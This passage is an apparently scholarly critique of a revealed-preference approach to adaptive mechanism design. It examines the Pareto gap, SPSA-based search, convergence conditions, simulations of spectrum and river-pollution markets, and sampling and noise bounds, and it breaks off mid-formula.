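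The designer's limits are shifted copies of one base limit, and the paper assumes that the function for any one of them is constant on the boundary of any other. The proof needs this assumption to replace a mixed strategy with a single point on the boundary. The assumption also prevents the boundaries from crossing. If the boundary of limit s crossed that of limit t, then gₜⁱ, the function for limit t, would be negative on one part of the boundary of s and positive on another. The limits must therefore be nested, from tightest to loosest.

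As with a budget that rises while prices stay the same, an agent that always plays on the boundary can't violate GARP, because a choice it made under a looser limit is never feasible under a tighter one. By Forges and Minelli's theorem, the numbers u and λ therefore exist. For linear limits, where p·x may not exceed mₜ, uₜ = mₜ and λₜ = 1 solve every inequality, as they did in the example.

We can repeat this for every agent and every value of φ. The gap is zero both for a toll that leads to the social optimum and for one that leads to the worst equilibrium, so the designer can't use it to choose between them.

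The argument used equilibrium only to show that the agents use their whole allowances in every probe. The gap is therefore zero whenever they do this, even if they are not in equilibrium. With linear limits, the gap is exactly the largest average amount that any agent leaves unused in any probe.

### What the paper concludes from the gap

In Corollary 1, Snow and Krishnamurthy claim more than consistency with some utilities. They claim that if the smallest possible gap is zero, the designer will find a socially optimal mechanism by minimising the gap, and that if it is positive, no mechanism can make the equilibrium socially optimal.

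The two-agent example contradicts the first part if "socially optimal" refers to the agents' own utilities. The gap is zero without any fee, yet both agents would be better off at (0,0). The second part never applies to exact equilibrium play under the paper's assumptions, because the gap is always zero. Outside those assumptions, it can be wrong. If the designer could set only fees between 1.5 and 2, both agents would choose 0 under every available mechanism. The smallest gap would be 3, so the designer would conclude that the social optimum could not be achieved, even though every available mechanism achieved it.

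The paper's simulations don't settle the matter. In the spectrum example, four firms face ten probes, and the gap falls steadily over 1,000 adjustments of the charge while the firms' total utility rises. The gap is positive because these firms play every power level with some probability and may find high power too expensive, so they leave some of their allowance unused. But a lower charge alone could produce both trends. It encourages firms to use more power, which reduces the gap, and it raises their total utility at any given level of power, because that total counts what the firms pay but not what the regulator receives. The gap could therefore fall and total utility rise even if the extra power caused more interference. A better test would be a simulation in which interference was strong enough that the firms gained from using less power.

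In a second simulation, three firms pollute a river, and the local authority adjusts the parameters that determine their revenues and costs. Snow and Krishnamurthy report that the gap reaches zero in fewer than 30 steps every time, and infer from their theorem that the firms' play is then socially optimal. Comparing the firms' total profit with the highest possible total would be a more direct check, and the simulation includes the formulas needed for it.

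### Limits that cross

The designer could instead use limits that cross, as the previous sections recommended for testing a single agent. Agents who use their whole allowances can then fail the test, but their play may still be efficient.

Suppose two transmitters belong to a joint network. Let A be their total power in band 1 and B their total power in band 2, and suppose each owner's utility is min{A + 2B, 2A + B}. They make these choices:

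| Prices | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | (1,4), cost 9 | (4,1), cost 6 | (5,5) |
| (2,1) | (4,1), cost 9 | (1,4), cost 6 | (5,5) |

Each owner has a utility of 15 both times. At prices (1,2), the two firms together can spend 15, so A + 2B can't exceed 15 and neither owner could do better. The same applies to 2A + B at prices (2,1). The play is therefore socially optimal, but firm 1 makes the same choices as the buyer who failed GARP. The gap is 3 because the inequalities treat firm 1 as if it cared only about its own power.

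These choices would pass the potential-game test from the previous section, because the test uses a single value v for the whole group. A designer could use the test's inequalities to check whether any increasing, concave total utility fits the data. But equilibrium play in a game with a concave potential also passes, so the designer couldn't tell whether the agents had reached the social optimum or merely an equilibrium.

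A measure of efficiency works better if it includes a model of inefficient play. In *Group consumption with caring individuals*, Cherchye, Cosaert and colleagues take this approach to groups such as households. Their model ranges from full co-operation to members who neither co-operate nor care about one another, and they measure how close a group's choices are to full co-operation. The Pareto gap doesn't include a model of inefficient play. In the example with two harmful agents, selfish play fits the efficient model perfectly, so the inequalities detect no inefficiency.

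### What the designer would need to know about externalities

If the designer knows that no agent's action affects anyone else, then equilibrium play is efficient, because each agent maximises its own part of the total, subject to its own limit, without changing the other parts. A gap of zero is then some evidence that the agents are choosing consistently, and hence efficiently. But the conclusion about welfare comes mostly from the assumption that actions don't affect others, and the evidence for consistency is weak when the limits never cross.

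A gap of zero is more informative when agents can affect but never harm one another. Suppose each agent chooses a single quantity, and nobody's utility falls when any agent chooses more, even after charges. If everyone uses their whole allowance, every agent has the highest utility it could have, so the outcome is socially optimal. For simple caps, the gap is zero exactly when everyone uses their whole allowance. These assumptions might fit neighbours who each decide how much to spend on flood defences, if each would gain from spending up to the limit.

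Ruling out harm isn't enough if agents also choose how to divide their allowance. Suppose two firms can each spend a budget of b on private equipment or on a shared mast. A unit spent on equipment is worth 1 to the firm that buys it, and a unit spent on the mast is worth 0.9 to each firm. Both firms spend everything on equipment, because 1 is more than 0.9, and their total utility is 2b. If they spent everything on the mast, it would be 3.6b. Neither firm harms the other and both use their full budgets, so the gap is zero, even though they get little more than half of what they could have had. The household test handles shared goods with personalised prices, but the inequalities for the Pareto gap have no equivalent.

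When agents do harm one another, the designer needs to know how much. Suppose a regulator knows that each unit of one firm's power costs the other firm 2 in money, and it charges 2 per unit. Each firm pays for exactly the harm it does, so its own best choice is also best for the group, counting the payments as income for the regulator. If a firm with a concave benefit from power still uses its whole allowance, the last unit must be worth at least 2 to it, so the regulator can conclude that full use is efficient. In the earlier example, another unit is worth only 1 to each agent, so both would choose 0, which is the right outcome, and the Pareto gap would be 3.

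## Searching for a better mechanism without estimating utilities

Although the Pareto gap is an unreliable guide to welfare, a designer can calculate it for any setting of the rules. Snow and Krishnamurthy search for the setting that minimizes it. Their Algorithm 1 uses no information about the agents except the value of the gap, so a designer who had a better measure of inefficiency could use that instead.

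### One step of the search

The obvious way to reduce the gap is to find its slope with respect to the parameters and change them in the direction that lowers it. The designer has no formula for the slope and must estimate it from measurements. Nudging each of the p parameters up and down would take 2p measurements of the gap, and each measurement requires observing play under all T probes. With seven parameters and ten probes, one estimate of the slope would take 140 games.

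Algorithm 1 uses a cheaper method called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which changes all the parameters at once. The designer chooses the T probes at the start and reuses them throughout. Step n then goes as follows:

1. The designer tosses a coin for each parameter, which gives a list Δ of +1s and −1s.
2. It sets the parameters to φₙ + cₙΔ, runs the T probes and records the equilibria, then does the same at φₙ − cₙΔ.
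3. It calculates the Pareto gap on each side, r₊ and r₋.
4. It estimates the slope for each parameter i as Gᵢ = (r₊ − r₋)/(2cₙΔᵢ).
5. It moves the parameters downhill and adds a random push w, drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the result lies outside the permitted range, it takes the nearest permitted point.

The update is

φₙ₊₁ = Proj(φₙ − aₙG + qₙw),

where Proj stands for the return to the permitted range. The step sizes shrink as the search goes on, with aₙ = a/n, cₙ = c/n^γ for some γ between 1/6 and 1/2, and qₙ = √(q/(n log log n)). (The last formula works only from n = 3.)

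Suppose a charge has two parameters, currently 1.0 and 0.5, with cₙ = 0.1 and aₙ = 0.25, and the coins give (+1, −1). The regulator tries (1.1, 0.4) and finds a gap of 0.50, then tries (0.9, 0.6) and finds 0.46. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives slopes of 0.2 and −0.2 for the two parameters. The new parameters are 0.95 and 0.55 before the random push is added.

Two measurements can't separate the effects of two parameters. If the true slopes are s₁ and s₂, the estimate of the first slope is roughly s₁ + s₂Δ₂/Δ₁. The second term is an error, but Δ₂/Δ₁ is as likely to be −1 as +1, so the errors tend to cancel over many steps. Maryak and Chin (2004), in *Global Random Optimization by Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation*, report that under fairly general conditions SPSA does about as well as changing one parameter at a time, with only 1/p as many measurements. Their example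 is the timing of a city's traffic lights, where measuring the delay for one setting might require a large group of people in the streets with stopwatches.

### Why the search adds noise

A search that only accepts changes that reduce the gap can get stuck at a local minimum. Suppose the gap has a local minimum of 0.3 at a charge of 1, then rises before falling to zero at a charge of 3. A small change from 1 in either direction raises the gap, so the search returns to 1. Several random increases in a row can move the charge past the peak between 1 and 3.

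The pushes have to shrink for the search to settle, but they shrink more slowly than the downhill steps. In the river simulation described below, where a = 0.5 and q = 0.001, qₙ is about a fifth of aₙ at step 10 and about 1.4 times aₙ at step 1,000, so the search can still leave a shallow valley late in the run.

The added noise makes the search very slow. Maryak and Chin (2001), in an earlier paper with the same title, cite a result that the error after n steps shrinks like 1/√(log log n) with added noise, compared with 1/n^(1/3) near a solution without it. At these rates, going from a thousand steps to a million would cut the error by only about 14% with the noise, but by 90% without it. Maryak and Chin also prove that SPSA can find the global minimum without added noise, because its slope estimates are already erratic, but this proof requires conditions that are more demanding and harder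 to check.

### What the convergence theorem needs

Snow and Krishnamurthy prove in Theorem 2 that φₙ converges in probability to the set of parameters with the smallest possible gap. This means the probability that φₙ is more than any fixed distance from the set goes to zero as n grows. The theorem relies on the earlier assumptions that utilities are smooth, concave and increasing, and it also requires smooth limits.

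If agents play exact Nash equilibria under the paper's assumptions, the gap is zero for every φ. The theorem then holds trivially, because the search starts at a minimum and only the random pushes move it.

The theorem matters more when agents leave some of their allowance unused, but its proof has a problem in that case. The proof uses a theorem from Maryak and Chin's 2001 paper that requires the function being minimised to have three continuous derivatives. Snow and Krishnamurthy's Lemma 1 states that the gap has them, but a very simple case shows that it may not have even one.

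Take a single firm with a power cap of 1 and a single probe, so that the gap is max(0, 1 − x), where x is the firm's power. Suppose power is worth 4 log(1 + x) to the firm and costs φ per unit. The firm would like to choose x = 4/φ − 1, and it chooses the nearest value between 0 and 1. The gap is therefore

- 0 if φ is at most 2,
- 2 − 4/φ if φ is between 2 and 4,
- 1 if φ is at least 4.

The slope jumps from 0 to 1 at φ = 2 and drops from 1/4 to 0 at φ = 4. (A charge above 2 also breaks the assumption that utility always rises with power, but without such a charge the gap would be zero throughout.)

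Extra agents can add more kinks because a group's gap is the largest of its agents' separate gaps, and its slope can jump when a different agent's gap becomes the largest. The proof does not account for this because its derivatives come from a linear programming formula that holds only while the same inequalities are binding. The search may well get past isolated kinks in practice, but the proof does not guarantee it.

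Maryak and Chin's theorem also requires q/a to exceed a constant that grows with the height of the hills between valleys. Algorithm 1 requires only that q and a be positive, and a designer who doesn't know the shape of the gap can't check the theorem's condition. In the river simulation, q/a is 0.002, which would be enough only if the hills were very low.

### Why a positive gap proves little after a finite run

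Snow and Krishnamurthy treat a positive minimum gap as proof that the social optimum is unachievable. But a designer who stops after 1,000 steps has only an upper bound on the minimum, the smallest gap found so far, and Theorem 2 doesn't give the number of steps that would be enough.

The single firm shows how the search can get stuck. Suppose the charge starts at 6 and the designer first tries 5.5 and 6.5. The firm uses no power at either charge, so both gaps are 1 and the estimated slope is zero. The estimate stays at zero until the search comes close to a charge of 4. Only the random pushes can move the charge that far, and with q = 0.001 they would typically move it by about 0.1 in 1,000 steps. The designer would report a gap of 1, although any charge of 2 or less gives a gap of zero.

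An earlier version of the paper, *Adaptive Mechanism Design using Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (2024), tried to guarantee that an efficient mechanism existed. It assumed that some φ turns the game into a potential game, and stated that equilibria in potential games are socially optimal. The two agents with utilities xᵢ − 2xⱼ are a counterexample to the second claim. Their game has the concave potential x₁ + x₂, but their equilibrium is the worst possible outcome.

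### The spectrum simulation

In Snow and Krishnamurthy's spectrum market, four firms each choose among 25 power levels. Firm i's utility is

vᵢ log(1 + aᵢ/(σ² + interference)) − (φ⁰ + φ¹ × total power)aᵢ,

where aᵢ is its power and σ² is background noise. The values vᵢ come from a normal distribution with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4, restricted to positive numbers. Each unit of a rival's power adds between 0 and 0.3 units of interference. The regulator adjusts a basic price, φ⁰, and a congestion price, φ¹.

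The search ran for 1,000 steps with ten probes on each side, so the regulator observed 20,000 games. A simulation can do this easily, but if real firms took a day to settle after each change, the search would take about 55 years.

The simulation drops several of the theorem's assumptions:

- The firms play a quantal response equilibrium, not exact best responses. The paper sets the "temperature" of their choices to 6. If this number divides the payoffs, as a temperature usually does, a firm plays an action worth 1 more only about 18% more often.
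- The probes use limits of the form √max(x − s, 0) − 1 ≤ 0. This function is flat for x below s and infinitely steep just above it, so it is neither concave nor smooth.
- The update rule given for this simulation has no random push, so it is not quite Algorithm 1.

The firms' random choices always leave some allowance unused, so the gap can't reach zero at any finite charge. By the paper's test, the regulator would have to conclude that the social optimum was unattainable, even if it was attainable.

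Snow and Krishnamurthy take the falling gap and the rising total utility as evidence that the two measures agree, but that total leaves out the regulator's revenue. The congestion price also creates its own externality, because a firm that raises its power raises the price every other firm pays. A lower φ¹ therefore looks like an improvement partly because it removes harm that the congestion price created.

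To see how lower charges alone could produce both trends, suppose two firms each choose a power of 0 or 1. Using power is worth 1 to the firm and costs the other firm 2, so both should stay silent. The firms follow the logit rule with η = 1, and a single probe caps power at 1. The regulator starts with a charge of 1 and lowers it:

| Charge | Chance that a firm uses power | Pareto gap | Firms' total utility | Total including revenue |
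|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −2.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 | −1.87 | −1.24 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | −1.46 | −1.46 |

As the charge falls, the gap shrinks and the firms' total utility rises, as in the simulation. But the firms interfere with each other more often, and the total including revenue falls. The final charges in the spectrum market, or a welfare figure including revenue, would help show whether the same thing happened there.

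### The river pollution simulation

The second simulation has three firms along a river. Firm i's output xᵢ causes pollution, and its profit is

(d₁ − d₂√(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − c₁ᵢ − c₂ᵢxᵢ)xᵢ.

A local authority limits the pollution at two monitoring stations to 100 units each. It adjusts seven parameters between 0 and 1: the six cost parameters and d₂, which determines how quickly the price falls as total output rises. Each of the ten probes changes how much pollution the firms emit per unit of output. A real authority could tax output but would find it much harder to set the demand curve or the firms' emission rates.

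The search reached a zero gap in fewer than 30 steps, or 600 games, in each of 200 runs from random starting points. This is far more practical than the number required in the spectrum market.

The firms are closer to exact maximisers here, but the limits don't fit the theory, which gives each agent a limit on its own action. At the monitoring stations, one firm's pollution reduces the room left for the others. Shared limits can make inefficient outcomes stable. Suppose two firms share a total allowance of 100, and each unit earns firm 1 a profit of 3 and firm 2 a profit of 1. If firm 1 uses 20 units and firm 2 uses 80, neither can expand, so this is an equilibrium with a total profit of 140. Giving the whole allowance to firm 1 would raise the total profit to 300. The firms use the full allowance in both cases, so with a single probe the gap is zero in both.

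The profit formula also violates the assumptions about utility. If c₂ᵢ or d₂ is positive, profit eventually falls as a firm's output rises, and the square root makes some of the derivatives of profit unbounded near zero output.

A zero gap here means the firms pollute up to the limit at one station or the other in every probe. The maximised total includes only the firms' profits, not the harm to others who use the river. Lower costs and a smaller d₂ both make extra output more profitable, so they could bring the gap to zero by encouraging the firms to pollute more.

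The 2024 version gives the parameters at the start and end of one run, with a slightly different profit formula. The gap reached zero at step 59, by which time d₂ had dropped from 0.198 to 0.018. In that formula, d₂ multiplies the only term through which one firm's output affects another's profit, so the authority had nearly removed the externality from the game, which few real regulators can do. A general fall in costs doesn't explain that run, because three of the six cost parameters had fallen and three had risen.

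### Other ways to search

A designer could minimise the same gap by other methods. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the gaps measured so far and uses it to choose the next φ, favouring settings where the predicted gap is small or the prediction is very uncertain. It tends to suit problems with few parameters and measurements that are hard to obtain, such as the two-part spectrum charge. Evolutionary strategies test a group of candidates and draw the next group from around the best ones. With ten probes per candidate, a group of 20 would take 200 games, as many as ten steps of Algorithm 1. Both methods require nothing more from the agents, but they don't correct the faults of the gap.

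There is some evidence that SPSA can compete with evolutionary methods. Maryak and Chin's 2001 paper tested it on a function of two variables with thousands of local minima. SPSA without added noise found the global minimum in all 50 runs, using 3,000 evaluations per run. In an earlier study, a genetic algorithm succeeded in 33 of 50 runs, using 9,000 evaluations per run. The comparison is loose because Maryak and Chin didn't know how large an area the earlier study searched. Their test function was also smooth and free of measurement error. With ten probes per evaluation, 3,000 evaluations would take 30,000 games.

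#### Searching with a simulator

Empirical mechanism design starts from better data. In *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, 2021), the designer has a simulator that takes a strategy for each agent and returns random samples of the agents' utilities. For each setting of the rules, such as the reserve price below which an auctioneer won't sell, the designer uses the samples to estimate how agents would behave in equilibrium, then compares the settings by their results.

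If there are finitely many settings, Areyan Viqueira's algorithm will, with high probability, find one close to the best. For continuous parameters, he uses Bayesian optimisation, which he tests on first-price auctions and a simulated exchange for online advertising.

Because this designer observes utilities, it can add them up and see the harm agents do to one another. A spectrum regulator would need a simulator that already contained the firms' payoffs, which is the information it lacks. Areyan Viqueira also points out that the method is only as good as the strategies the designer includes. If real bidders find a better one, the estimated equilibrium may be wrong.

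#### Asking agents to compare two actions

A regulator without a simulator could ask the firms simple questions. In *Learning generalized Nash equilibria from pairwise preferences*, Krupa and Bemporad (2026) ask each agent which of two actions it would prefer, given what the others are doing. The agents never report a utility or their best action. The method looks for a generalised Nash equilibrium, which is an equilibrium in a game where one agent's choice can restrict another's, as in the river example. It can therefore handle shared limits, but the designer must know them.

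The method gives each agent an estimated cost function Ĵ and adjusts it to fit the agent's answers. It models the probability that the agent prefers action x to action y as

1/(1 + exp((Ĵ(x) − Ĵ(y))/d)),

where d is larger when the two actions are farther apart. Without d, a clear preference between two nearly identical actions would force the estimated cost to be extremely steep.

The designer then solves the estimated game and uses the solution to choose the next question. One option is the agent's action at an equilibrium of the estimated game, shifted to explore new areas. The other is the agent's estimated best response to the other agents' actions at that equilibrium, with random noise added. The shift and the noise shrink as answers accumulate, so the questions concentrate around the likely equilibrium.

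This procedure finds an equilibrium under fixed rules but doesn't improve the rules. A designer could repeat it with different charges to predict how the firms would respond to each. But each question holds the other agents' actions fixed, so the designer can't learn from the answers, any more than from equilibrium play, how much those actions matter to the agent being asked.

To learn about the harm, the regulator would have to ask a firm to compare outcomes in which its rival behaves differently. For instance, it could ask whether the firm would rather have a quiet rival or a payment of 1. But a firm that expected its answer to affect its rival's charges would have a reason to exaggerate the harm.

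## Working from samples and noisy observations

So far the designer has known exactly what each agent played, but real records can be wrong. When a firm randomises, the regulator must estimate the probability of each power level from a limited number of observed draws. Even when a firm always uses the same power, the regulator's meter may misread it.

Averaging several readings of a fixed power cancels random errors in the meter, but if the firm plays a mixed strategy, averaging its draws can hide what it is doing. For example, a firm that uses power 0 half the time and power 1 the other half averages 0.5, a power it never uses.

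### Estimating feasible payoffs from a sample

Barbara and colleagues calculate how many plays an observer must see to estimate the feasible payoff set of a two-player game. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1. An estimate is accurate to within ε if every payoff table in the true set has a table in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε in each entry, and vice versa. The observer wants this accuracy with probability at least 1 − δ.

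In the earlier game, Column always plays Left. If Row never plays Top, Row's payoff from Bottom must be at least its payoff from Top. If Row mixes and plays Top with probability π > 0, the two payoffs must be equal. A table that gives Bottom 1 and Top −1 therefore fits only the first case. The nearest table with equal payoffs gives both 0, which changes each entry by 1. So the distance between the two feasible sets stays at 1 however small π is, even though play in the two cases becomes more alike as π shrinks.

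To tell the two cases apart, the observer needs on average at least

ln(1/(4δ)) / ln(1/(1 − π))

plays. With δ = 0.05, that is 160 plays if π is 1%, and 1.6 million if π is one in a million. Since π could be smaller still, no finite number of plays is always enough.

One way out is to assume that any action a player uses at all has at least some known probability π_min. Barbara and colleagues show that the number of plays needed is then of the order of

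log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − π_min)) + (n + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where n is the number of actions each player has. The term with π_min is the cost of finding out which actions the players use, and the term with ε² is the cost of estimating how often they use them. Rare actions can easily dominate. With δ = 0.05, the explicit lower bounds in the proofs are about 1,600 plays for π_min = 0.001 and about 1,000 plays for an accuracy of ε = 0.01.

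A simple method achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. The observer counts how often each action appears and returns every payoff table for which those frequencies form an equilibrium. Once the observer has seen every action the players use, the error in Row's payoffs is at most four times the total error in Column's frequencies. If Column plays Left 25% of the time and the sample shows 30%, the frequencies of Left and Right are each off by 0.05, so the payoff error is at most 0.4. As in the tax example, the evidence about Row's payoffs comes from Column's mix.

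A large sample lets the observer accurately estimate the set of payoff tables consistent with the observed play, but not necessarily the payoffs themselves, because even the exact set contains the table of zeros.

### Allowing for small mistakes by the players

The jump disappears in an approximate equilibrium, where no player can gain more than a small amount α by deviating. Let d be Row's payoff from Bottom minus its payoff from Top against Left. If Row always plays Bottom, d can be as low as −α. If Row plays Top with probability π, it loses πd on average when Bottom is better, so d can be as high as α/π. When Top is better, Row loses (1 − π) times the difference on average, so d can be as low as −α/(1 − π).

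With α = 0.2 and π = 0.05, the upper limit is 4, which has no effect because payoffs between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2. The lower limit moves only from −0.20 to −0.21. An observer who never saw Row play Top would therefore make almost no error.

The tolerance is expensive if it is small. Barbara and colleagues prove that in the worst case the observer needs on the order of

(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α)

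plays, so halving α doubles the requirement. The hard cases involve actions with a probability close to α/2. With α = 0.1, an observer who wants an accuracy of 0.1 may have to distinguish a 5% chance of Top from a 6.5% chance. The first allows d to reach 2, while the second limits it to about 1.54. With α = 0.01, the observer has to distinguish 0.5% from 0.65%, which takes about ten times as many plays.

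The same counting method matches this rate when ε is small, roughly below 1/√n. For larger ε, the proven upper bound has an extra term, which comes from actions that the players use but that don't appear in the sample.

An observer can use a tolerance even when the players make no mistakes. The wider set of payoffs it allows contains the true ones, and the observer can estimate this set without assuming a minimum probability. The tolerance also gives some protection against recording errors. If the observer required exact equilibrium, a single play of Bottom misrecorded as Top would force the observer to conclude that the two payoffs are equal.

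All these results assume independent draws from strategies that stay fixed while the observer collects the sample.

### Sampling error in the Pareto gap

The Pareto gap is less sensitive to rare actions because it depends only on average values of the limit functions, one for each agent and pair of probes. Snow and Krishnamurthy replace each of these with an average over N sampled actions. If the values of the limit functions span a range of at most G, they bound the probability that the true gap exceeds the sample-based one by no more than ε. With n agents and T probes, this probability is at least

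(1 − 2e^(−2ε²N/G²))^(nT²).

For an error of 0.1, a range of 1, 500 samples, 10 probes and 4 agents, the term in brackets is about 0.99991. Raising it to the power 400 gives a guarantee of about 96%. The guarantee falls quickly with fewer samples, to 76% with 400 and below 1% with 250. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound.

The paper's proposition compares the true gap with the expected value of the sample-based gap, which the designer doesn't know. But the argument also works for the gap the designer calculates. If every average is within 0.1 of its true value, relaxing the inequalities by another 0.1 makes up for the errors. The formula also multiplies probabilities as if the 400 averages were independent, though many of them reuse the same draws. Adding up the 400 chances of failure avoids this assumption and still gives 96%.

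Sampling also tends to make the estimated gap too large. With the nested linear limits described earlier, the gap is the largest average amount that any agent leaves unused in any probe. Four agents and ten probes give 40 estimates, and the largest is likely to be one that chance has raised. If the 40 true averages are equal and single draws have a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimated gap will be about 0.03 too high with 500 draws per probe. The bias is larger when agents play more erratically, so a search may favour mechanisms that merely make play steadier.

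These errors matter because the search relies on small differences. In the earlier one-step example, the regulator compared gaps of 0.50 and 0.46. To guarantee that each gap was within 0.02 of its true value, the regulator would need 12,500 samples per probe, 25 times as many as for an error of 0.1. A search can use fewer because random errors partly cancel over many steps, but the bias remains. Snow and Krishnamurthy's convergence theorem therefore requires the number of samples to grow without limit as the number of steps grows.

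Even at 500 samples per probe, a search with 1,000 steps and ten probes on each side would take 10 million plays, or 19 years at one play a minute.

### The distributionally robust gap

Snow and Krishnamurthy deal with a small sample differently, by preparing for the worst strategies that could plausibly have produced it. They consider every distribution of actions within a 1-Wasserstein distance ρ of the recorded one. This distance is the smallest average shift in actions that turns one distribution into the other. If a firm always uses a power of 0.6 and the record always shows 0.5, the distance is 0.1.

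Let Θ be a single draw of everyone's actions in every probe, and let h(u, λ, Θ) be the relaxation that the inequalities would need if they used this draw instead of averages. The robust gap is

min over u and λ of the maximum over Q of E_Q[h(u, λ, Θ)],

where Q ranges over the distributions within ρ of the sample. If the true strategies are among them, the true gap is no larger than the robust gap. The reason is that h is the largest of several shortfalls, and the average of the largest shortfall is at least as big as the largest average shortfall.

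For the same reason, the robust gap can be too high even when the sample is perfect. Suppose that under one charge, two firms with a power cap of 1 each use power 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently. Each leaves half its allowance unused on average, so the Pareto gap is 0.5. But at least one firm uses no power three-quarters of the time, so the robust gap is 0.75 with ρ = 0. If a different charge led both firms to use power 0.4 every time, both gaps would be 0.6. A designer minimising the robust gap would choose the second charge, although the first has the smaller Pareto gap.

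Snow and Krishnamurthy state that a search using the robust gap converges to the mechanisms with the smallest true gap. The example shows that this doesn't follow, because the robust gap is an upper limit on the true gap, and the mechanism with the lowest upper limit may not have the lowest true gap.

#### Computing the worst case

Since Q can be any of infinitely many distributions, the designer can't check them one by one. Snow and Krishnamurthy rewrite the problem as a semi-infinite program, which has finitely many unknowns but infinitely many constraints. The designer chooses u, λ, w ≥ 0 and v₁, …, v_N to minimise

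ρw + (v₁ + … + v_N)/N

subject to

h(u, λ, Θ) − w × (distance from Θ to sample k) ≤ vₖ

for every sample k and every possible Θ. We can think of w as a price for moving a sample. Then vₖ is the most damage that moving sample k could do, after subtracting the price of the move.

An exchange method solves this by adding constraints only as it needs them:

1. Solve the problem with the constraints collected so far.
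2. For each sample, search for the actions Θ that violate its constraint most.
3. Add the violated constraints and repeat, until no violation exceeds a tolerance τ.

The proven limit on the number of rounds is on the order of (1/τ + 1)^(2nT+2). With three agents, five probes and a tolerance of 0.1, this is 11³², or about 2 × 10³³. In Snow and Krishnamurthy's simulations of that case, the method took about 8 rounds on average.

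The worst-case bound is far too pessimistic for that example, but the example is easy. Each simulated agent's utility depends only on its own two actions. With the paper's utilities and random prices, each agent almost always has a single best choice, so repeated samples from a probe would be identical and have no sampling error. The number of rounds also excludes the work within each round, which includes a separate search around every sample.

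Choosing ρ is the more serious difficulty. The guarantee assumes that the true strategies lie within ρ of the sample, but Snow and Krishnamurthy acknowledge that the designer can't ensure this because the designer doesn't know the true strategies. The sample may also have to be enormous before a small ρ is safe. For smooth distributions over d quantities, with d above 2, the distance typically shrinks only like N^(−1/d), where N is the number of samples. Four agents who each choose one quantity in ten probes give d = 40, so halving the distance would take about a trillion times as many samples.

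A designer who wants only an upper limit on the Pareto gap can avoid all this. In the example with 500 samples, the designer can add 0.1 to the sample-based gap, and the result will be a correct upper limit at least 96% of the time.

### Testing for rational choice when records are noisy

Measurement error causes a different problem for the revealed preference tests, because an agent that chooses consistently may fail GARP if the observer records its choices wrongly. Krishnamurthy gives a test that limits how often such errors lead to a false rejection.

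Suppose the agent chooses xₜ at prices pₜ, and the observer records yₜ = xₜ + wₜ. The noise wₜ is independent of the choice and has a known distribution. The observer first finds F\*, the smallest F for which the inequalities

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ(pₜ·(yₛ − yₜ) + F)

have a solution with every λₜ > 0. (This is the additive relaxation from the test of a single agent.) The observer then simulates the noise many times and calculates

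M = max over t ≠ s of pₜ·(wₜ − wₛ),

which is the most that noise alone distorts any cost comparison. For a test at the 5% level, it rejects rational choice if M exceeds F\* in no more than 5% of the simulations.

Suppose the true choices satisfy Afriat's inequalities. Replacing them with the recorded choices changes each cost difference, but adding M is always enough to compensate, so F\* can't exceed the actual value of M. The test rejects only if F\* is in the top 5% of M's distribution, which requires the actual M to be in the top 5% too. The test therefore wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time.

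The dataset that failed GARP has recorded choices (1,4) at prices (1,2) and (4,1) at prices (2,1), and its F\* is 3. If each recorded quantity has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.4, M exceeds 3 only about 1.8% of the time, and the test rejects rational choice. If the standard deviation is 0.5, M exceeds 3 about 5.8% of the time, and the test accepts rational choice. The observer therefore needs a reliable estimate of the noise from another source, such as repeated readings of a known quantity.

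If the agent is rational, then F\* ≤ M, but the converse can fail, although Krishnamurthy states that the two are equivalent. Suppose the true choices are the inconsistent pair above, and the only error is that the record shows (6,1) instead of (4,1). Then F\* falls to 1 and M is 4, so F\* ≤ M even though the agent is inconsistent. The limit on false rejections still holds, but an agent that passes the test may not be rational.

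#### Several agents

*Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks* (Gharehshiran, Hoiles and Krishnamurthy, 2015) extends the test to potential games. For each pair of observations, it adds up the sizes of all the agents' noise terms, and M is the largest of these sums. The limit on false rejections still holds, but M grows with the number of agents, which makes inconsistent play harder to reject. The proof would also work with the largest of the agents' terms in place of their sum. With ten similar agents, this could lower the cut-off considerably while keeping false rejections within the test's limit.

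Gharehshiran and colleagues applied the single-agent test to Ontario's ten electricity zones, using 79 days of data from January 2014. As in the Ontario data described earlier, every zone failed when they assumed no noise, so they estimated how much noise each zone's data would need to pass. For four zones, including Toronto, they judged this noise too large relative to average consumption. They counted the other six as consistent with utility maximisation.

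This shows how much error one would have to assume, but not that the error existed. They argue that the noise is normally distributed because each zone combines many independent consumers, but that describes variation in consumption, which the meters may have recorded quite accurately.

### Choosing probes to reduce false acceptance

The 5% limit applies only to false rejection, so a test that never rejected anyone would satisfy it. The chance of accepting an inconsistent agent depends on the probes, and Krishnamurthy adjusts them to minimize this chance.

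The observer starts with a set of prices and simulates noisy records of inconsistent choices. The share that passes the test estimates the false acceptance rate. The observer then adjusts the prices to lower this rate using SPSA, which Snow and Krishnamurthy also use to adjust the mechanism. This version of SPSA finds only a local minimum, so starting from different prices might lead to better ones.

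Gharehshiran and colleagues try this in a simulated social network with three agents and 20 observations. Malicious agents play a concave potential game, while normal agents choose at random. Adjusting the probes reduced the false acceptance rate to about 30%, while the false rejection rate stayed below 5%. A 30% false acceptance rate is still high given that the noise was at most 0.1, on actions that ranged from 1 to 50 for the normal agents.

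This rate counts only cases where the true choices are inconsistent and the test accepts them. It leaves out random agents whose choices happen to be consistent, so the chance of mistaking a random agent for a rational one is higher than this rate. The observer also has to decide in advance what irrational behaviour looks like, and probes that work well against random choices may do poorly against an agent that follows a fixed habit.

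### How much data to collect and what to report

For the Pareto gap, the earlier bound gives a rule for the number of samples. To be within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the designer needs about

N = (G²/2ε²) ln(2nT²/δ)

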